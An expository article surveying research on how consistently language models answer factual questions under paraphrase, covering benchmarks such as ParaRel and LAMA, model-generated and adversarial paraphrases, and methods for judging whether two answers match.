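# Consistency of language models' factual answers across paraphrased questions

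## Facts, paraphrases and consistency: the basic notions

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or a missing word. Much of that text states facts, so the trained model can answer factual questions, often correctly. But its answer may change with the wording of the question. In an example from *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (Hagström et al., 2023), a model completes "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. Redpath, a Scottish painter, died in Edinburgh in 1965. The two answers cannot both be right, so comparing answers across wordings exposes some errors even when the correct answer is unknown.

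Research on factual consistency measures how often a model keeps its answer when only the wording of the question changes. The problem has persisted across several generations of models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks (standard test sets with known answers). Average accuracy typically changed only a little between wordings, but results on individual questions were much less stable. The mismatch rate, the share of questions whose grade under the original wording differs from the majority grade across the wordings, reached more than 23%. Average accuracy can hide this because the questions a model starts getting wrong under a new wording may roughly offset those it starts getting right.

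### Relational facts and their wordings

Many of the tests use relational facts, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Anne Redpath, died in, Edinburgh). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) say that a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". A sentence with such a gap is called a cloze query. These queries are easy to produce in large numbers because Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts as triples. A researcher can write one template per relation ("[X] died in [Y]"), insert thousands of subjects, and take the expected answers from the database.

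To test consistency, the researcher needs a paraphrase set for each relation, which is a group of templates that all query the same object. Under the logical definition, paraphrases must have exactly the same meaning, and very few pairs of natural sentences do. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) observe that linguists accept a broader, approximate equivalence. They call such pairs quasi-paraphrases and list 25 operations that generate them.

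In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) explicitly adopt the looser notion for ParaRel, their hand-checked collection of templates. For place of birth, ParaRel includes both "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is native to [Y]". The two can differ in meaning, since people do call themselves natives of towns they moved to as infants, but most readers would take both as requests for a birthplace. Under the looser notion, a model may sometimes change its answer because the meaning shifted slightly. How much this matters depends on how carefully the paraphrases are written.

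Whether two different answers contradict each other also depends on the relation. A person has only one place of death, so naming two different cities is a contradiction. But Greece has several neighbours, so a model that names Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another has made no mistake. Elazar and colleagues therefore measure consistency only on single-answer relations, labelled N-1 in the papers because any number of people may have died in Edinburgh, but each died in only one place. For relations with many correct answers, they also record how often the model's answers match, but they call this determinism and do not treat a difference as a contradiction.

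Even on a single-answer relation, two different answers do not always contradict each other. Elazar and colleagues note that a city and the country it lies in are compatible as birthplaces. Hagström and colleagues point out that the list of permitted answers for that relation contains both Glasgow and Scotland. A scoring program that only compares strings will count these two answers as a disagreement.

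All of this assumes that each question is unambiguous and has a settled answer, which the databases do not guarantee. In the ParaRel data, Hagström and colleagues found the SNES-CD, a games console, listed once as a Sony product and once as a Nintendo product. They also found that "Audi R8" named both a racing prototype and a sports car. Of the 900 entries for the relation "official language", 280 were duplicates, and the researchers dropped the relation after concluding that its questions can have more than one correct answer. After the cleaning, 21,830 of the original 23,097 entries remained.

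Facts that change over time cause similar trouble. One item in Petroni and colleagues' test reads "Dani Alves plays with ___" and expects Barcelona, though Alves played for several clubs. If a model names two of them in response to two wordings, the inconsistency is at least partly due to the question, which doesn't specify a date.

### How a model produces an answer

The early studies mostly tested masked models. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. During its training the developers hid words at random positions in a text, and the model learned to restore them from the words on both sides. Given "Dante was born in [MASK] in the year 1265", BERT assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the tester takes the most probable entry as the answer. In symbols, for a subject x and a template t, the answer is

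ŷ = argmax P(y | x, t), over all words y in the vocabulary.

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this rule, which reports only the most probable answer, can produce different answers to paraphrases. BERT was asked who made DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. Its top answer was Intel for "DirectX is developed by" and Microsoft for "DirectX is created by". The paper's log probabilities, read as natural logarithms, give Intel about 35% and Microsoft 11% under the first wording, and Microsoft just under 11% and Intel 10% under the second. The answer changed because Intel's probability fell below Microsoft's, which hardly moved.

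Tests on masked models usually restrict the answer further. Petroni and colleagues accept only objects that consist of a single token, the unit of text (a word or a piece of one) that a model handles. Elazar and colleagues let the model choose only among objects that occur in the data for the relation, because it might otherwise complete "originally aired on" with a word such as "tv", which is grammatical but uninformative. Under these rules the model cannot decline to answer. Even if its training text never mentioned Anne Redpath, it has to name a place, and its guess may differ between two wordings.

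Chat models, by contrast, are autoregressive. They assign probabilities to the next token given all the tokens so far, add one token to the text, and repeat. The probability of a whole text w₁, w₂, … is the product of the probabilities at each step, ∏ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). A chat model asked about Redpath's death can reply with a city, a paragraph, or an abstention, which is a reply that declines to answer.

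Cloze queries suit such models poorly because the gap may fall in the middle of the sentence and the models read only from left to right. Jiang and colleagues left them out for this reason. Hagström and colleagues tested LLaMA, a family of autoregressive models from Meta, by computing the likelihood of every permitted answer and taking the most likely one. Their LLaMA figures therefore describe how the model ranks a fixed list of answers, and its top-ranked answer may differ from what it would write if a user asked the question.

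Free generation also requires a rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and users of chat products usually see sampled text. Suppose a model gives Edinburgh 60% and London 30% as the first word of its reply. Greedy decoding would always choose Edinburgh, but sampling would choose London in about three runs out of ten, even when the wording stays the same. If a researcher samples once per wording and gets two different answers, the difference may therefore come from sampling rather than from the wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by using greedy decoding or by drawing many samples for each wording.

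### Consistency is not accuracy

Answer consistency means agreement between the answers themselves, whether they are right or wrong. Elazar and colleagues print some answers that BERT-large, the larger of the two standard BERT models, gave under three wordings each. Four of their cases cover the possibilities:

| Question | Correct answer | Answers under three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff |
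| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft |
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg |
| Developer of iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony |

The Yahoo! Messenger answers are perfectly consistent but wrong, even though the correct answer appears in the question. The three iCloud answers are also wrong, but they differ from one another. A grader who recorded only "right" or "wrong" would miss that difference, because all three answers would get the same mark.

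Elazar and colleagues show how much consistency and accuracy can differ by including a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the relation's most common object. It scores 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. It gets nearly a quarter of the answers right because a few objects account for many of the facts in the data. Jiang and colleagues report that in their data French makes up more than half of the correct answers for "native language". The same method scores 22.0% in their experiments, but only 2.2% when they give every distinct answer equal weight.

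When a relation has only one correct answer, a model that is right under every wording must also be consistent, but a consistent model can give the same wrong answer every time. A high consistency score therefore doesn't establish accuracy, and accuracy measured with one wording may not hold for others. For this reason, studies tend to report both figures along with some combination of them.

### Where the question came from

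Interest in the subject grew out of a 2019 proposal by Petroni and colleagues. They suggested that a language model might do some of the work of a conventional knowledge base, which answers formal queries and takes a lot of labour to build, without needing a schema or human annotation. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) credits them with introducing the idea. Petroni and colleagues also built a test called LAMA ("language model analysis") to see how much relational knowledge existing models held. On the largest part of LAMA, which covers 41 Wikidata relations, BERT-large ranked the correct object first for 32.3% of the facts. Each relation had one hand-written template. Petroni and colleagues knew that other templates would give better or worse results, and argued that their figures were a lower bound on what the models knew.

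Jiang and colleagues tried to raise that bound with LPAQA, a collection of alternative prompts that they took from Wikipedia sentences and made by translating templates into German and back. The accuracy of the smaller BERT-base model rose from 31.1% to 34.1% with the best single prompt per relation, and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts. Some gains came from tiny edits, such as changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for a sportsman's position, which added 23.2 points on that relation. BERT-base reached 52.6% when a fact counted as known if at least one of the collected prompts produced the right object, although some of those answers could be lucky, since the model had dozens of attempts per fact.

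Jiang and colleagues treated sensitivity to wording as an obstacle to measuring what a model knows. Two years later, Elazar and colleagues measured the sensitivity itself, because a knowledge base should return the same object however the user phrases the query. Recent work often combines the two views. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where a model answers the original question correctly but fails on an equivalent paraphrase. Such failures suggest that the model has the fact but does not reliably produce it, though the paper acknowledges that it is hard to determine directly whether a model truly "knows" something. A correct answer under one wording can also be a lucky guess, and guesses are right fairly often when one answer dominates, as "French" does for native language.

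## Writing paraphrases that ask for the same fact

A changed answer shows inconsistency only if both wordings ask for the same fact. For ParaRel, researchers collected and checked the wordings largely by hand. In more recent studies, one language model writes the paraphrases and others filter them. This method is cheaper and works on any question, but some of the paraphrases ask for something slightly different.

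### ParaRel: templates checked by hand

Elazar and colleagues started from the 41 relations in LAMA, the test by Petroni and colleagues, and left out three that were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of entity. For the other 38 they built up the paraphrase sets in four steps:

1. They took the LAMA template as the base pattern.
2. They added prompts from LPAQA, the collection by Jiang and colleagues. Because a program collected those prompts, some of them don't express the relation, and Elazar and colleagues kept only the correct paraphrases.
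3. They searched Wikipedia with SPIKE, a search engine that can look for grammatical structures, for sentences containing a known subject and object. They extracted further templates from these sentences by hand.
4. The annotators added wordings of their own.

Two more experts then corrected all the templates and discarded those they could not agree on. This left 328 templates, with 2 to 20 per relation and an average of 8.63.

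Most of the paraphrases in ParaRel differ only slightly. In a sample of 100 pairs, Elazar and colleagues found a synonym substitution in 41, such as "expired at" for "died in", and a change of function words in 16. Ten pairs differed in tense and seven in voice. ParaRel therefore mainly tests whether a model gives the same answer after light edits to a short statement, while the questions people type into a chat window vary more.

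To check the collection, the researchers showed graduate students pairs of completed sentences, one using the base pattern and the other a newer template, and asked whether they were paraphrases. The control pairs combined templates from different relations but kept the same subject and object, so the students could not rely on the names. The students agreed with the expected label on 95.5% of 156 paraphrase pairs and 98.3% of 61 controls.

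These figures are probably a little generous, because the researchers asked the students to reconsider any pair where their first answer differed from the expected one. The students also compared each new template only with the base pattern, while consistency scores compare every template with every other. Two templates that are both close to the base may be further from each other.

### What the 2023 audit found

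Hagström and colleagues call the cleaned version of ParaRel described earlier ParaRel*. They removed 1,267 entries, 900 of them from the "official language" relation, which they dropped. In the relations they kept, duplicates never exceeded 10% of the entries.

The cleaning did not change the templates, some of which produce awkward English when a program fills them in. "[X] is [Y] citizen" becomes "is France citizen", and one entry reads "Solar Mass is named after Sun", without the article. Hagström and colleagues measured how much these flaws affect pairwise consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer. They also looked at overlapping answer options, such as Glasgow and Scotland, and at subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Nokia N9. The table gives their results for two of the models on a scale from 0 to 1.

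| Feature of the test item | BERT-large: with / without the feature | LLaMA-65B: with / without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two templates is unidiomatic | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| The object is unidiomatic in the sentence | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.68 |
| The relation's answer options overlap | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| The subject's name overlaps with the answer | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.76 |

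The first three features go with lower consistency and the last with higher consistency, presumably because a model can copy "Nokia" from the question without knowing anything about the phone. These effects are large compared with the differences between models. In the same study, LLaMA-65B scored only 0.04 higher overall than the much smaller LLaMA-7B.

The comparison for overlapping options is less reliable because it sets 12 relations against 18 others, which may differ in other ways too. The paper also gives figures for pairs in which both templates are unidiomatic, but with standard deviations of about 0.7 across six relations. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have standard deviations that large, so those figures probably contain an error.

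It is debatable whether awkward templates should count against a model. Hagström and colleagues think they should when the fault is mild, because a person understands "died at Edinburgh" and a robust model ought to give the same answer. That seems a fair standard for models. But a score that mixes awkward and natural sentences is a poor estimate of how a model handles natural ones, and judging by the table, it seems too low.

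### Paraphrases written and filtered by models

Templates only work where many questions share one relation. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to paraphrase whole questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500). Some prompts included a randomly chosen structural tip, such as reordering the clauses or replacing words with safe synonyms. Others specified a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. Both kinds included an instruction not to change the meaning.

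Each candidate then had to pass a word-overlap test, which removes near-copies. The researchers divided the number of words the paraphrase shared with the original by the length of the shorter text, and kept the paraphrase only if the result was below 0.8. For example, "Where did Anne Redpath die?" has five words. "In what place did Anne Redpath die?" shares four of them, so it scores exactly 0.8 and fails. "Anne Redpath passed away in which place?" shares only the name, so it scores 0.4 and passes. The names in a short question take up much of the permitted overlap, so a paraphrase has to change most of the other words.

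The other two tests concern meaning. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as judge, had to confirm that the two questions have the same intent and assumptions. A smaller model then tested for two-way entailment, meaning that each text must follow from the other, and its score had to reach 0.75 in both directions. A paraphrase that adds a condition would normally fail this test, because the longer question may imply the shorter one but not the reverse. (Researchers also use two-way entailment to compare answers.) On GSM8K, an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question remained.

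Five people judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs from this process "ask the exact same thing". Their verdicts matched the automatic ones 98.0% of the time on TruthfulQA, 96.9% on SimpleQA, 94.6% on MATH-500 and 92.4% on GSM8K. The lower agreement on mathematics is unsurprising, since a word problem contains many quantities and conditions, and carelessly rewording any of them can change the solution.

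This design is somewhat circular because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them, and was also one of the 13 models tested. To address this, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge that also had to approve every paraphrase. When the second judge was GPT-5, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. In the repeated analysis, average accuracy still changed little, and the mismatch rate remained well above zero.

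The effect varied by model, however. With GPT-5 as second judge, the mismatch rate fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for LLaMA-3 8B (13.68% to 13.10%) and rose slightly for Qwen-3 0.6B. So faulty paraphrases can explain very little of the weak models' instability, but they may explain a third to a half of the instability that the first analysis attributed to some strong models. Faghih and colleagues did not report the same check for the factual benchmarks, where the original agreement was higher.

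### How small errors in meaning add up

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, the correct answer may change too. The grader will then mark a model wrong for giving the new answer, and the model will look inconsistent even though it answered the paraphrase correctly.

A low drift rate per paraphrase can still affect many sets. If each paraphrase drifts with probability d, independently of the others, the share of sets of k paraphrases that contain at least one drifted paraphrase is

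1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

Suppose that 3% of paraphrases drift, independently of one another, and each set contains eight. The chance that a set contains at least one drifted paraphrase is then 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. The 3% is close to the rate of disagreement between people and the filters on SimpleQA. On GSM8K, the disagreement was 7.6% before the stricter judging, and using that rate instead raises the chance to about 47%.

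How much this distorts a score depends on how much weight the score gives to a single odd wording:

- **Set disagreement rate**, the share of sets with at least two different grades, is the most exposed. One drifted paraphrase is enough to make a set count as inconsistent, so up to 22% of sets could be affected in the example.
- **Accuracy on all wordings**, the share of questions that a model answers correctly every time, is exposed in the same way, but drift pushes it down. It therefore inflates the gap between this score and accuracy on any wording.
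- **Pairwise consistency** suffers less. About 6% of pairs would include a drifted paraphrase (1 − 0.97²).
- **Average accuracy** could change by at most 3 percentage points.
- **Mismatch rate** should hardly change if the model is otherwise steady, because it depends on the majority grade. At least four of the eight paraphrases would have to drift, which would happen in fewer than one set in 10,000.

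These are upper limits, since a model may still give the expected answer to a slightly altered question. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because some questions are harder to reword than others and drifted paraphrases probably cluster in the same sets. Clustering would mean fewer affected sets but more drifted paraphrases in each. This may be why stricter judging roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate on GSM8K, which would not be expected if drift were independent. It may also be that a single bad paraphrase changed the majority answer on questions the model was already answering inconsistently.

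Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as conservative lower bounds, because a finite set of filtered paraphrases cannot cover everything that real users might write. The point about coverage is sound, but paraphrases that drift in meaning inflate the measured mismatch rate. For a strong model with a mismatch rate of 2 or 3%, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Paraphrases chosen because they cause errors

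Faghih and colleagues kept or discarded paraphrases without looking at how the tested models answered them. *Hallucination-R1* instead trains a paraphrase generator to find wordings on which a model fails. The generator starts as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores its outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The generator trains on about 7,000 questions that another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answers correctly in their original wording.

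In the first stage, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each paraphrase preserves the meaning. The reward is zero if it does not. Otherwise, the generator receives one point, plus up to about one more for differing from the other paraphrases of the same question. In the second stage, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B also answers the reworded question, and DeepSeek-V3 compares its answer with the reference. A wrong answer adds two points to the reward, and an answer that is merely broader, narrower or abbreviated adds one. If the answer is still correct, the total reward falls to zero, even for a faithful paraphrase.

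The researchers then tested several models on questions that each had originally answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, a single paraphrase from the trained generator led Qwen2.5-3B to answer incorrectly in 40.1% of cases. When the generator produced five paraphrases per question, at least one caused an error in 86.7% of cases. The rates for GPT-5, a stronger model, were 9.9% and 26.0%, even though the generator had never trained against it. The paraphrases that caused errors were similar in length and grammatical depth to those that did not, so greater complexity does not explain the failures.

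It is less clear how much the training contributed. The researchers gave untrained models the same prompt, which asks for a paraphrase that exposes the answering model's weaknesses and suggests devices such as double negatives and archaic language. When Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from TruthfulQA, single paraphrases from the untrained DeepSeek-V3 caused errors in 50.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator. With five attempts, the rates were nearly equal, at 84.5% and 85.8%. Training can therefore make a small generator competitive with the far larger DeepSeek-V3, but a large model can find damaging paraphrases with a suitable prompt alone.

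Much of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, which caused errors in only 30.3% of cases, seems to have come from producing more valid paraphrases, and less of it from making the valid ones harder. The study counts a failure only if the paraphrase passes the meaning check, and the untrained model's paraphrases passed 64.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% after training. Dividing the error rates by these pass rates gives an error rate among valid paraphrases of about 47% before training and 52% after. These figures are approximate because the pass rates come from the whole benchmark and the error rates from the questions that Qwen2.5-7B first got right.

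Drift is a greater danger here than in a neutral sample, because a paraphrase that changes the question but is wrongly accepted by the judge is likely to produce an apparent error and earn a high reward. Training can therefore favour paraphrases that exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as the answering model's. In a human check of 100 questions, *Hallucination-R1* reports that people accepted 83.0% of the first paraphrases, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 87.5% on the full benchmark. The sample is small, so the gap may be chance. If it is real, at least 5% of the paraphrases DeepSeek-V3 accepted ask for something else. That would matter little for a model that fails 40% of the time, but it would matter more for GPT-5, whose error rate on TruthfulQA with a single paraphrase was only 6.2%.

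### Why worst-case and average-case rates are not comparable

An average-case rate estimates how often a model fails on a paraphrase drawn from some population. A worst-case rate is the share of questions for which a search finds at least one failure, so it can only rise as the search continues. If a model failed at random on 10% of paraphrases, five attempts per question would produce at least one failure on about 41% of questions (1 − 0.9⁵), even though the failure rate per paraphrase would still be 10%. GPT-5's rate rose from 9.9% to only 26.0%, which suggests that its failures are concentrated on certain questions.

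The 86.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and the mismatch rates of up to about 23% that Faghih and colleagues report measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that models have become less consistent or that one study is wrong. The first figure comes from a generator trained to cause errors, counts the worst of five attempts, and covers only questions that the model originally answered correctly. The second comes from paraphrases chosen without regard to the answers, uses the majority grade, and covers all questions, including those where rewording turned a wrong answer into a right one.

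Two worst-case rates may not be comparable either, because each depends on the strength of the search. When *Hallucination-R1* used a generator half the size, the five-attempt rate for Qwen2.5-7B on SimpleQuestions was 66.4% instead of 73.7%. The average-case rate is the relevant one for estimating how often ordinary users will get a different answer, provided the paraphrases resemble what those users write. A worst-case rate is more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses to fix, or to anyone who expects users to try several wordings until they get the answer they want.

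## Deciding whether two answers state the same fact

Once a model has answered every wording of a question, the researcher has to decide which of its answers agree. "Edinburgh" and "Edinburgh, Scotland" do, but a program that checks for identical text would count them as different. Most work on this problem compares a model's answer with a reference answer, which is the correct answer stored with the question. The same methods can compare two model answers, but then the researcher cannot assume that either is right.

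A strict method counts some equivalent answers as disagreements, which makes a model look less consistent than it is, while a permissive method misses some real disagreements. The methods below are ordered roughly from strict to permissive.

### Comparing the words

The strictest method restricts the model to a fixed list of answers, as ParaRel does for each relation, and counts two answers as the same only if they are the same entry. This separates Edinburgh from London without anyone having to judge, but it fails when the list contains two names for the same thing. Hagström and colleagues note that the options for religious affiliation include both "Islam" and "Muslim", so a model that answers "Islam" to one paraphrase and "Muslim" to another counts as inconsistent.

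Chat models write free text, which a program usually normalises before comparing it. The program converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and often articles. "The Beatles." and "beatles" then match, but "Tim Cook" and "Timothy Donald Cook" still do not. Numbers need their own rules. On mathematical questions, Faghih and colleagues convert equivalent forms, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as the same answer.

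Alias lists, which give other names for an entity (a person, place or thing), solve the Tim Cook problem. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) collected aliases from Freebase, a large database of entities, and accepted any of them in place of the reference answer. For "Sun Life Stadium", for example, they also accepted "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Pro Player Park". Measured accuracy rose from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. On TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are entities, it rose from 49.9% to 54.7% with aliases from Wikipedia. In each of three datasets, the researchers then read 50 answers that had been marked wrong until the aliases were added, and agreed with 48, 47 and 50 of the changes.

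An alias list only helps with names it contains. Freebase had aliases for just 32% of the answers in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Alias lists also fail when the question is about the name itself. One SQuAD question asks for Everton football club's nickname, and the alias list would accept "Everton F. C." because it treats that name as equivalent to "the people's club".

A looser method counts shared words. If two answers have a and b words and share s of them, their token F1 score is

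F1 = 2s / (a + b).

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected cases where scoring answers by word overlap works and where it fails. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" score 0.8, which is reasonable when the question asks which teachers are retiring. But "P is not equal to NP" and "NP is not equal to co-NP" also score above 0.8 because they share five of their six words, even though they are different claims about computational complexity. "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" describe the same range but score zero.

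### Comparing the meaning

Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words. BERTScore, a common version, uses BERT to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, then measures how close the two answers' vectors are. "Doctor" and "physician" should come out close even though they are different words. But "Glasgow" and "Edinburgh" should too, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. This is a serious weakness for factual answers, since a wrong answer is usually the same kind of thing as the right one.

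Two-way entailment handles the two cities better, because neither answer follows from the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use it in *Semantic Uncertainty* to group answers by meaning. If the question is where Anne Redpath died, "Edinburgh" and "She died in Edinburgh" follow from each other, so they match. The test is too strict about harmless additions. "Travis Barker" does not entail "Travis Barker, the drummer of Blink-182", so the test separates two answers that name the same man.

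Bulian and colleagues instead trained a classifier on human judgements. Raters saw the question, a passage, the reference answer and a candidate answer, and accepted the candidate if it gave the person asking at least the same information as the reference, left out nothing important and added nothing misleading or superfluous. The researchers gathered more than 23,000 ratings and used about 9,000 to train BEM, a version of BERT that takes the question and both answers as input. The table shows how often each method agreed with the raters on a separate test set.

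| Method | Agreement, cut-off at 0.5 | Agreement, cut-off tuned on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

These figures cover only the harder pairs, because Bulian and colleagues left out answers that matched a reference exactly. BEM comes close to the level of agreement between human raters, since two raters of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. The embedding method did worse than simple word counting, so a more permissive method isn't necessarily more accurate.

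BEM can use the question to interpret "secondary school" as referring to the teachers, but it makes mistakes when an answer adds detail. Bulian and colleagues found that it generally accepts a more specific answer, such as one with a middle name or a more precise date, even though the answering model may have invented the detail.

BEM is also difficult to use for consistency because its training labels are directional. A candidate answer may improve on the reference but may not fall short of it, whereas agreement between two model answers is mutual. A symmetrised version of BEM agreed with the raters on 84.6% of pairs. Some drop was inevitable because the labels were directional, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the symmetrised version recognises mutual agreement.

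### Model judges

Most recent studies use another language model to judge whether two answers match. How lenient the judge is depends mainly on its prompt. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the grader for SimpleQA, which compares a reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, both "Wout Weghorst" and a sentence that adds the minutes of his goals count as correct under the grader's instructions.

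Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions and the grader rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of them by mistake. The two results are compatible. If all the acceptances were right, the person gave 959 correct answers and the grader wrongly rejected 1.6% of them. These few errors made up more than a quarter of the rejections because nearly all the answers were correct. Similarly, when most pairs of answers in a consistency test agree, a few matching pairs wrongly marked as different can make up a large share of the reported disagreements.

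*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), which introduces a training method called Con-RAG, uses a judge to compare two model answers. For short answers, the judge must say whether the two sentences are consistent with each other, yes or no. For long answers, it must say whether they present the same core information. Neither prompt includes the question. With the long-answer prompt, the judge can recognise rewordings that word-overlap measures miss. It called 62.8% of pairs consistent in a set of long answers where BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, averaged 8.6 out of 100.

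The short-answer prompt is riskier. "Glasgow" and "Scotland" are logically consistent, so a judge that takes the prompt literally should accept them as a match even if the question asked for a city. A judge may also treat "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" as different if it lacks the context that the question was about teachers. The study also used LLaMA-3.3-70B to judge the LLaMA answers and GPT-4o to judge the Qwen answers, so a difference between the two model families may partly come from the judges.

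Recent comparisons with human labels put the accuracy of model judges at around 90%, though they mostly concern grading against a reference answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, the judge Qwen3-32B agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests legal question answering, agreement was 88.3%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. It was especially strict with answers that were accurate but underspecified.

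A single agreement figure can hide differences between a judge's performance on matching and non-matching pairs. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested whether judges can tell that two database entries describe the same entity. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. But when the prompt included the known label, the correlation with human ratings was 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs and 0.78 to 0.87 for non-matching pairs. Evaluators should therefore check a judge separately on each type of pair.

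Some studies combine several verdicts. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used four judge models and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averaged three grades from one model and added an "unknown" grade for cases where the judge cannot tell whether the answers align. These procedures reduce random variation but don't remove errors that all the verdicts share, such as a tendency to reject vague answers.

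### Hard cases and the rules for them

Whether some pairs of answers state the same fact depends on which rule the evaluator chooses. Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) looked for such cases by running the SimpleQA grader ten times on each reply and reading the replies whose grades varied most. Two of the replies discussed below come from that search.

If a model gives someone's birthplace as Glasgow in one answer and Scotland in another, an evaluator can treat the two as different, but this penalises the model for answers that may both be true. Accepting any place that contains the other avoids this but rewards vagueness, because "Europe" would match almost every European birthplace. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the level in the question, as in "which city". This is probably the best choice for a new test, although every paraphrase must then preserve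 the specification. For existing questions, an evaluator could record "compatible but less specific" as a separate verdict, though the score would then no longer be a single number.

Two answers may give the same date with different precision. One item in SimpleQA Verified asks for the day, month and year of the artist Mohammed Racim's birth, which was June 24, 1896. A model might give the full date under one wording and only "1896" under another. The natural rule is to compare answers at the precision the question requests, so these two answers differ. Someone has to record that precision for each question, and a question that only asks "when" doesn't specify one. If the evaluator compares only the years, "March 1896" and "June 1896" will match even though they contradict each other.

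The original SimpleQA instruction requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120,000, an answer of 124,000 passes, but if the reference is 124,000, an answer of 120,000 fails. To compare two model answers with this rule, an evaluator must first decide which one sets the precision. Haas and colleagues replaced the instruction with an acceptable range for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. (This F1 score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones and does not measure word overlap.) Such ranges take work to set, and they cannot show whether two wrong numbers agree with each other.

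Other evaluators use general rules. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which concerns financial questions, requires counts to be exact unless the question specifies a precision, and requires percentages to match to one decimal place. *Grading the Grader* (2026) allows a 3% tolerance for the results of data analysis. That tolerance may suit a computed quantity, but for dates it would let 1965 match any year from 1907 to 2023.

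An evaluator can ignore hedges and compare only the claims, so that "Probably Edinburgh" matches "Edinburgh". This discards the difference in stated confidence, which may matter to a user. Wei and colleagues also count a contradiction as incorrect even when it is hedged, as in a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too.

The same grader rejects a list that contains the right answer, such as "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst". The equivalent rule for comparing two answers on a single-answer relation would require both to contain exactly the same names. That rule may be too strict when the question allows several answers. Bulian and colleagues' raters, for example, accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference had only "HIV/AIDS". Counting any shared name as a match would allow for such cases, but a model could then appear consistent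 by listing many candidates every time.

One way to handle abstentions is to give them their own label, as Faghih and colleagues' study does. Two refusals then agree, a refusal disagrees with any answer, and a model that always declines counts as perfectly consistent. The alternative is to drop every pair that includes an abstention, which can leave few pairs to compare. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1.0%. If Haiku declined at that rate under two wordings, at most 24.7% of its pairs would remain, probably for the questions on which it was most confident.

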